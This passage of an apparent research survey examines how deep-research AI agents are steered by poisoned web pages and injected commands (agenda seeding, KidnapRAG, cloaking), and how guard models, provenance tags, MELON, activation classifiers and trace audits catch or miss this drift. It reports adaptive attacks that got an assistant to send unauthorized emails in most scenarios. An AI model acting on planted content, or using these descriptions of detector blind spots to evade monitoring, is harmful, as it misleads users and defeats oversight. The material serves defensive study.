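In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) added a guard model to the research agent DeerFlow. The model checks the user's request, the research plan, the sources and the final report. It can revise a request, plan or report that has a moderate problem and stop the run for a severe one. When its confidence is low, it refers the decision to a person, which happened in about 21% of cases.

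The tests used 828 requests, many of them harmful or deliberately malformed. With the guards, the share of risky items that the system stopped or corrected rose by an average of 16.5 percentage points across five models. The table shows what each added guard contributed with o4-mini.

| Guards in use | Risky items stopped or corrected | Harmless items refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 13.7% |
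| Request | 45.1% | 6.4% |
| Request and plan | 48.4% | 6.5% |
| Request, plan and sources | 50.1% | 6.8% |
| All four | 53.7% | 6.5% |

Checking the user's request accounted for more than half of the improvement, but it does not protect against a poisoned source. The plan and source guards together added about five points.

The source guard was weak even against obvious attacks. When the researchers rewrote genuine sources to include things like phishing and malware, the guard detected at least one malicious source in only 12% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. It gives flagged sources the lowest score but still passes them to the model that writes the report.

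The plan guard caught 85% to 90% of defective plans but also flagged 16% to 58% of sound ones. It checks for plans that stray from the user's instructions, among other defects, so it might catch a subtask on sonofusion. But the test plans had deliberate and often blatant defects, such as steps that ignored the user's budget. The researchers also limited the agent to one round of planning, so they didn't test whether the guard could catch a plan that changed after the agent had read a poisoned source. They mention consistency checks between stages as a possible extension but did not build them.

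The guards added about five to seven minutes to runs that had taken two to three. That may be acceptable for a long report, but it is a lot of extra time for the small gain from the guards that deal with plans and sources.

### Why some attacks may always get through

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate behaviour. Suppose an agent could face either of two situations that look identical to it. In one, a claim is true and the agent should act on it. In the other, an attacker has made the claim up. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability $p$. Then

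$$P(\text{falls for the attack}) + P(\text{rejects the true claim}) = p + (1 - p) = 1.$$

Making the agent more suspicious lowers the first probability and raises the second by the same amount. The agent can do better only if it gets information that distinguishes the two situations, for example by asking the user or checking an independent record.

Whether such indistinguishable situations exist depends on what the agent can check, and the proof doesn't show that they always will. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect them to become more common as agents gain autonomy, because attackers can invent endless contexts and each verification method covers only some of them.

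A research agent is in a better position than an email assistant because it can search for more evidence. But if it required confirmation from many sites for every criterion, it would also reject genuine criteria that were too new to have spread that widely.

### Combinations, and attackers who know the defence

Most researchers have tested one defence at a time. Pan and colleagues tested RQA, paraphrasing, filtering and wider retrieval separately, as Luo and colleagues did with their four defences. RQA and wider retrieval would be a natural pair to test together, because RQA leaves planted documents in the results and wider retrieval dilutes them. If each reduced PRISM by the same proportion as it did alone, the two together would lower it from 38.5% to about 11%. The real reduction could be smaller, because both may keep out the same planted claims.

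Huang and colleagues combined defences across stages but didn't adapt their attacks to get past the guards. Testing with adapted attacks is rare in this field. Of the 34 studies in Luo and colleagues' survey, 14 evaluate a defence, and almost none of those test it against an attacker who knows about it and plans around it.

There are two partial exceptions. The FORGE articles were meant to pass perplexity filters, but not the other defences. Luo and colleagues designed a version of agenda seeding to defeat their own defence, provenance tagging. It mentioned the metric on a second site, which removed most of the benefit of tagging. The verification prompt still cut this version's wins from 18.8% to 6.9%, but the attack had not been designed to get around the prompt.

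Tests with fixed attacks can make an agent look much safer than it is. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their original emails, and it sent an unauthorized reply in under 1% of cases. They then gave an attacking model the assistant's instructions and let it revise its emails after each failure, with up to 45 attempts per scenario. The attacking model succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, and its first email worked 61% of the time.

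## How can drift be detected in an agent's trace?

A trace, the record of an agent's run, can often show which page led to a particular search. Deciding whether that search was drift is harder, because pages also prompt new searches in ordinary research. Researchers have tested several automatic signals on search agents. Measuring a search's distance from the user's question raises too many false alarms to be useful alone, and checking where new concepts came from misses most attacks. Rerunning the agent without a particular page gives better evidence, but only after someone has identified that page as suspicious.

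### What the trace has to contain

An auditor needs the root query word for word, every later query in order, and the text the agent had read before it wrote each one. The trace should also include every version of the plan, since the FORGE transplant suggests that a changed list of subtasks is harmful in itself. The auditor also needs the page where each new concept in a query first appeared, which software can find afterwards by searching the saved text.

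The trace needs to include the pages the agent received, not only their addresses. Luo and colleagues point out that a website can recognize an agent's requests and send it a different page from the one people see, which is called cloaking. Anyone who later followed the agent's citations would find a harmless page. They suggest fetching cited pages again from an independent location and comparing them with the originals, which is possible only if the trace includes those originals. None of the 34 studies in their survey specifically examined cloaking.

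Users of commercial products usually get much less than this. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, had to reconstruct traces from the web pages on which five commercial agents displayed their progress. Grok displayed no planning steps, so they couldn't assess its planning. For the others, they could assess only what the companies chose to show.

Drift can be checked for during a run or after it. A live alarm has to be based on what the agent has done so far, ideally before the search runs, and each false alarm interrupts someone's research. An audit after the run can also use the finished report, a website's history and repeat runs of the agent. It can still prevent harm if it happens before the user relies on the report.

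### Distance from the question

The easiest live alarm to build measures the cosine similarity between each follow-up query and the root query. Luo and colleagues tested their similarity filter against agenda seeding, the attack that introduces an invented metric. The median similarity was 0.42 for queries that named the metric and 0.60 for follow-up queries in unattacked runs, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. The filter's threshold flagged 39.2% of the steered queries and 9.1% of the ordinary ones.

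Whether those rates are good enough depends on how common steered queries are. If 1 query in 100 is steered, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.392}{0.01 \times 0.392 + 0.99 \times 0.091} \approx 0.04.$$

If 1 query in 100 were steered, about 24 of every 25 alarms would be false. In the attacked runs, 240 of the 1,066 follow-up queries named the metric, so 56% of alarms would be right if the error rates were the same. A detector that looks useful in an experiment with many attacks can therefore be nearly useless in ordinary use. For half the alarms to be right when 1 query in 100 is steered, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 9.1% to about 0.4% while the detector still caught the same share of steered queries.

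False alarms also accumulate over a run. With five ordinary follow-up queries and independent errors, the share of clean runs that raise at least one alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.091)^5 \approx 0.38.$$

With 20 follow-up queries, 85% of clean runs would raise at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because queries in the same run tend to resemble each other. False alarms would then cluster, so fewer clean runs would raise any, but those that did would raise several.

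Unlike the filter, an alarm has to catch only one of a run's steered queries. If a run contained two searches for the metric and the errors were independent, the alarm would catch at least one 63% of the time.

A threshold set for one agent may also be wrong for another, since some agents change direction far more often. Distance is probably more useful in an audit, for deciding which queries in a long trace to read first. Because the two distributions overlap, the auditor should read more than just the most distant queries.

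### Where a new concept came from

Agents take many of their new search terms from pages they have read, so it isn't suspicious that a concept came from a page. It is a stronger sign of drift if only one site had mentioned the concept when the agent searched for it. Provenance tagging, the defence that Luo and colleagues designed, relies on this idea.

One system checks each follow-up query for a named concept, meaning an acronym or a capitalized phrase of several words. If only one of the sites read so far has mentioned the concept, the system tags the query. It labels any page the agent first finds through a tagged query, and the label stays with the page while the agent takes notes and writes the report. The agent is instructed not to let criteria or claims decide its conclusion if only labelled pages support them. This is because a search for an invented concept, such as a made-up index,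 will return pages that mention it, so those pages are not independent evidence that it matters.

The tag appeared in 21.2% of attacked runs, with a false-tag rate of 3.8%. It reduced the attacker's wins from 32 of 160 runs (20.0%) to 24 (15.0%). Without an attack, the agents still picked the best product every time, and token use rose by about 1%.

If the false-tag rate is a share of runs, this signal would falsely tag about a tenth as many clean runs as the distance alarm would flag with five follow-up queries. Even so, if attacks were as rare as 1 run in 100, only about 5% of tagged runs would be real attacks.

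The tag also missed most of the attacks. Follow-up queries included the metric's name in about three quarters of attacked runs without a defence, but only about a fifth of runs got a tag. In the Kimi-K3 run on power stations, for example, two planted sites had mentioned the index before the agent looked it up, so a rule that looks for a single site would not apply.

The researchers deliberately arranged this in the version of agenda seeding they designed to defeat tagging. Tagging reduced its win rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference of two runs. The researchers suggest looking for better evidence of independence, such as links between publishers, the history of each page and the date when a concept first appeared. An auditor has time to check these. The rule for recognizing concepts is also narrow, and would presumably miss an invented criterion written in lower case, or a misleading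 number like the molecular weight that led one agent to pursue the wrong compound.

### Comparing the trace with a clean run

An auditor can compare the trace with one from a run of the same question without planted pages, if one exists. Choi and colleagues defined two measures for this comparison in their study of KidnapRAG, the attack that leads an agent through a chain of irrelevant searches.

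Path divergence measures how far the agent's reasoning moved from the clean run. The researchers turn each step of reasoning into an embedding, giving a sequence $Z_C$ for the clean run and $Z_A$ for the attacked one. They also record the direction of change between neighbouring steps, $\Delta Z_C$ and $\Delta Z_A$. The runs may differ in length, so an algorithm called dynamic time warping pairs up their steps, matching one step to several where necessary. If $W$ is the average cosine distance between the paired items, then

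$$D = \alpha\,\frac{W(Z_C, Z_A)}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{W(\Delta Z_C, \Delta Z_A)}{2},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between what the steps are about and how they change.

Target redirection measures whether the reasoning moved toward the attacker's answer. Let $a_1$ and $a_m$ be the embeddings of the first and last steps in the attacked run, $y_t$ that of the attacker's answer and $y_c$ that of the correct answer. Then

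$$S = [\cos(a_m, y_t) - \cos(a_1, y_t)] - [\cos(a_m, y_c) - \cos(a_1, y_c)].$$

The score is positive if the agent moved more toward the attacker's answer than toward the correct one. The researchers calculated both measures for 1,200 attacked runs, about half of which ended with the attacker's phrase in the output.

| Measure | Agent | Average in successful attacks | Average in failed attacks | Correlation with success |
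|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path divergence | ReAct | 0.407 | 0.304 | .52 |
| Path divergence | WebThinker | 0.389 | 0.365 | .10 |
| Target redirection | ReAct | 0.305 | −0.067 | .64 |
| Target redirection | WebThinker | 0.314 | 0.039 | .68 |

Path divergence is a weak indicator of whether an attack on WebThinker succeeded. An agent can follow an unusual search path and still return to the original question, or deviate only slightly and accept a false answer. Two runs of the same agent without an attack will also diverge somewhat, and comparing successful attacks with failed ones doesn't measure by how much.

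Target redirection works better, but partly because it comes close to measuring the outcome. In a successful attack, the last reasoning step often contains the attacker's phrase, so the step's embedding will be close to that of the phrase. An auditor also needs to know both the attacker's answer and the correct one to calculate the score, so it can be used to study known attacks but not to detect attacks as they happen.

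Choi and colleagues also tried a detector that needs no clean run. They gave OpenAI's moderation system, which checks for harmful content, the agents' reasoning up to the step where the agent retrieved the final planted document. For ReAct with Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, it flagged between 77% and 100% of the reasoning under other attacks but none under KidnapRAG. For WebThinker with QwQ, it flagged 4% under KidnapRAG. Repeated searches for an invented person's quotation don't look harmful, even when they are unrelated to the user's question.

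### Running the agent again without the page

An auditor who suspects a particular page can remove it and run the agent again from the point where it appeared. In the notation used earlier, this compares $f(q, E_t)$ with $f(q, E_t \setminus \{d\})$, where $d$ is the suspect page. Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so each version needs several runs. If the agent searches for an invented index in 8 of 10 runs with the page and 1 of 10 without it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

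In the agenda seeding experiment, Luo and colleagues made the comparison between attacked and clean runs more precise by saving the model's outputs and reusing them whenever a prompt was identical. Each attacked run therefore matched its clean counterpart exactly until the first planted page appeared. An auditor could reuse outputs in the same way if the trace included every prompt and output.

If removing one page changes nothing, the auditor should remove every page that mentions the suspect concept, because another planted page may make the same claim. If removing a page does change the search, that shows only that the page influenced it, and good pages also influence searches. For example, the agent wouldn't search for Mack Rides without the article that names it as the manufacturer of Lost Gravity. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) raises the same concern about tool-using agents in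 general, warning that causal signals can make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

### What MELON does, and why search is different

A related test removes the user's request and keeps the pages. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents this test for agents that use tools such as email and banking. If a command on a page has taken control of the agent, the agent's next action should depend mainly on that page, so it should take the same action even without the user's request.

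At each step, the system runs the model a second time with everything the tools have returned so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as summarizing the text and following any instructions in it. The system stores any tool call this masked run produces. It then compares the real agent's proposed calls with all the stored ones and stops the agent if any pair has a cosine similarity above 0.8. It keeps calls from earlier steps because the masked run has no user task to finish and may carry out the attacker's command several steps before the real agent does.

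On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, MELON reduced the average success rate of four injection attacks on GPT-4o from 16.1% to 0.2%. When there was no attack, it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 80% to 68%. It roughly doubled the cost of calling the model. MELON raised false alarms on 9 of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website, and Zhu and colleagues argue that such requests are risky anyway.

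MELON would need substantial changes to work for search. It compares tool calls, and nearly all of a search agent's calls use the same tool, so it would have to compare mainly the words of each query. A bigger problem is that the neutral request makes the masked run act on commands. MELON might well catch KidnapRAG, whose documents tell the agent what to search for, but a page about an invented index contains no command. The masked run would then have nothing to carry out, so the real agent's search for the index would have no match.

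Suppose the neutral request instead told the model to search for whatever seemed important on the page. The masked run might then search for the index, but on other pages it would also produce many legitimate leads. A match would no longer mean much. One could try to measure how much the user's question raises the probability of a query $x$ by calculating

$$\log \frac{P(x \mid q, E_t)}{P(x \mid E_t)}.$$

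This untested adaptation would give a low score to a query that only the pages explain, such as a search for a quotation from an invented person. It would probably still miss the search for the index, because the question about the best power station makes that search more likely.

MELON checks only tool calls, but a research agent does most of its harm through what it writes. In 73% of the 66 missed attacks that the researchers examined, the attacker aimed to change what the agent wrote, for example to persuade a user to buy something expensive.

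Later systems try to attribute each action to its cause. *AttriGuard* (2026) classifies a tool call by whether the user's task justifies it or retrieved text is driving it. It assumes that in legitimate work the user's instruction is the main cause of the next action, while outside text mostly supplies evidence and parameters. But in search, the query is itself a parameter, so a page that supplies it can determine what the agent investigates.

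*CausalArmor* (2026) compares how strongly the user's request and untrusted text influence actions that need special permission. It runs its resource-intensive checks only when the untrusted text has more influence. On AgentDojo, this brought attack success close to zero while the agent remained about as useful as an undefended one. But ordinary searches rarely need special permission, and the most recent page may legitimately influence a follow-up query more than the user's request does.

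### Checking every step against the request and the sources

An audit can also divide the whole trace into small parts and check each one. DeepHalluBench, a benchmark that Zhan and colleagues built, does this with language models. The software splits the user's request into separate conditions, the plans into single actions and the notes and report into single claims. It then checks for several kinds of failure:

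- It compares each claim with the pages the agent cited. If those pages don't support the claim, it searches everything the agent retrieved. Support elsewhere means the agent cited the wrong source, and no support anywhere means it made the claim up.
- It gives a model the user's request, the earlier actions and relevant findings that passed the claim check. The model judges whether the next action strays from the request or relies on an earlier unsupported claim.
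- It matches actions to the conditions in the request and lists any condition that no action addressed.
- It groups the retrieved passages by topic and gives the agent a penalty for ignoring relevant groups while using less relevant ones.

The claim checker was right 95.2% of the time on FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset, and 87.3% of the time on a scientific one. The other checks had no standard test, so two annotators labelled 20 traces by hand. Each trace had about 440 parts, or 8,800 in total, which is far too many for a person to check on every run. The researchers used those labels to refine the software over three rounds, so its agreement with them doesn't show how well it would do on new traces.

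The table gives the results for six agents on 100 questions. A step here is a single planned action.

| Agent | Steps that strayed from the request | Conditions that no step addressed | Steps based on earlier errors | Claims made up or wrongly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% | 22.0% |
| OpenAI | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 22.1% |
| Perplexity | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% | 22.0% |
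| Qwen | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% | 22.8% |
| Salesforce | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% | 32.0% |
| Grok | not visible | not visible | not visible | 27.7% |

These agents seldom took a step that clearly strayed, but most of them left a large share of the user's conditions unaddressed. An auditor who only looked for strange queries would miss that failure, because a neglected condition produces no query. The rates would probably be lower in everyday use, because the researchers chose 75 of the questions on which two other agents had made many errors and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer.

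An auditor with limited time should start near the beginning of the trace. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the run. Agents also relied more on early search results than on later ones, even when the later ones were more relevant.

The benchmark contains no planted pages, and its checks would probably miss many of them. A false claim passes if the agent reported it accurately and cited the page it came from. The software then uses that claim, along with other findings, to judge later actions. Once the findings include a page's claim that an index predicts satisfaction, a search for that index looks sensible. The checks might be more likely to flag a subtask on sonofusion, because it strays further from a request about commercial fusion.

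### Reading the model's activations

Researchers have also looked for drift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) recorded the activations at the last token after the model had read only the user's task, and again after it had read the task together with an outside text. They then trained a simple classifier on the difference between the two.

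The data consisted of more than 500,000 examples, some with an extra instruction inserted into the outside text. Across six models, the classifier scored above 0.99 out of 1 at separating examples with the extra instruction from those without it. It also recognized kinds of malicious instruction that were absent from its training data. One advantage of the method is that it doesn't depend on what the model writes, which could conceal an instruction's influence.

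But this classifier learned to detect instructions, from examples labelled by whether the text contained one. It flagged a question as drift when the question was inserted into a text as a direct instruction, but not when the same question was a natural part of the text. It would therefore probably miss a criterion planted in an ordinary buying guide. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial products don't have. The test involved a single reading of an outside text, whereas drift in search can develop over many hops.

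Later work applied the idea to agents' actions. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of hijacked runs, cites the 2024 study as the closest prior work but labels drift at each tool call. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector that uses the whole trace. The table compares this detector with a simpler classifier that relies on surface features such as keywords.

| Kind of attacked run | Runs | Caught by the simpler classifier | Caught by DriftNet |
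|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker controls everything after the injection | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Only some actions serve the attacker | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| The agent obeys after a delay | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| All | 775 | 57.9% | 98.5% |

The simpler classifier also flagged 17% of runs in which the agent had resisted the attack, because the attacker's text was still in the trace. DriftNet was much better at finding one or two bad actions in an otherwise normal run, which is what an auditor of search traces needs. However, it learned from agents that obeyed injected commands, so these results don't show whether it would recognize an agent that sincerely followed a false lead.

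### A short audit of an invented trace

Suppose a user asks whether Lost Gravity suits nervous riders. The first search returns the park's own page, an encyclopedia article, a forum thread and a planted ride guide. The guide is mostly accurate, but it introduces a fictitious "Lateral Calm Index" and presents it as a better predictor of comfort than height or speed. The agent then writes four more queries. The distance alarm is triggered when similarity falls below 0.45. All the values in the table are made up.

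| Query | Similarity to the question | Distance alarm | Sites that had mentioned the named concept | Provenance tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lost Gravity height and top speed" | 0.71 | No | Four | No |
| "Mack Rides lap bar design" | 0.36 | Yes | Two | No |
| "Lost Gravity Lateral Calm Index" | 0.62 | No | One (for the index) | Yes |
| "Roller coasters with the best Lateral Calm Index" | 0.55 | No | Two | No |

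The third of these queries returns a planted table of scores on another site, and the fourth returns more praise for Skylark, the coaster at the top of that table. In its report, the agent tells the user to avoid Lost Gravity and ride Skylark.

The distance alarm goes off once, for a useful search about how the ride holds people in their seats. The provenance tag correctly marks the first search for the index but misses the next one, because two sites have mentioned the index by then, even though the agent found the second site only by searching for the index. MELON and the activation classifier would probably find nothing, since no page contains a command. The report would also pass a check against its sources, because the planted pages do contain its claims.

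The auditor replays the run from the end of the first search, ten times with the guide and ten times without it. The agent searches for the index in nine runs with the guide and in none without it. To test the query that set off the distance alarm, the auditor also removes the two pages that mention Mack Rides, and the agent stops searching for lap bars. The replays show that pages prompted both searches, so the auditor still has to judge whether each search served the user. Information about restraints could help a nervous rider. But the index appears only on the planted sites, which are all a few weeks old, and without the guide the agent bases its answer on the ride's height, speed and restraints.

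If the attacker had published the guide on two sites and the first search had returned both, the tag would have missed every query. Removing either copy alone might have changed nothing, because the agent could still have learned about the index from the other. The auditor would have needed to notice the unfamiliar index in the report and remove every page that mentioned it.
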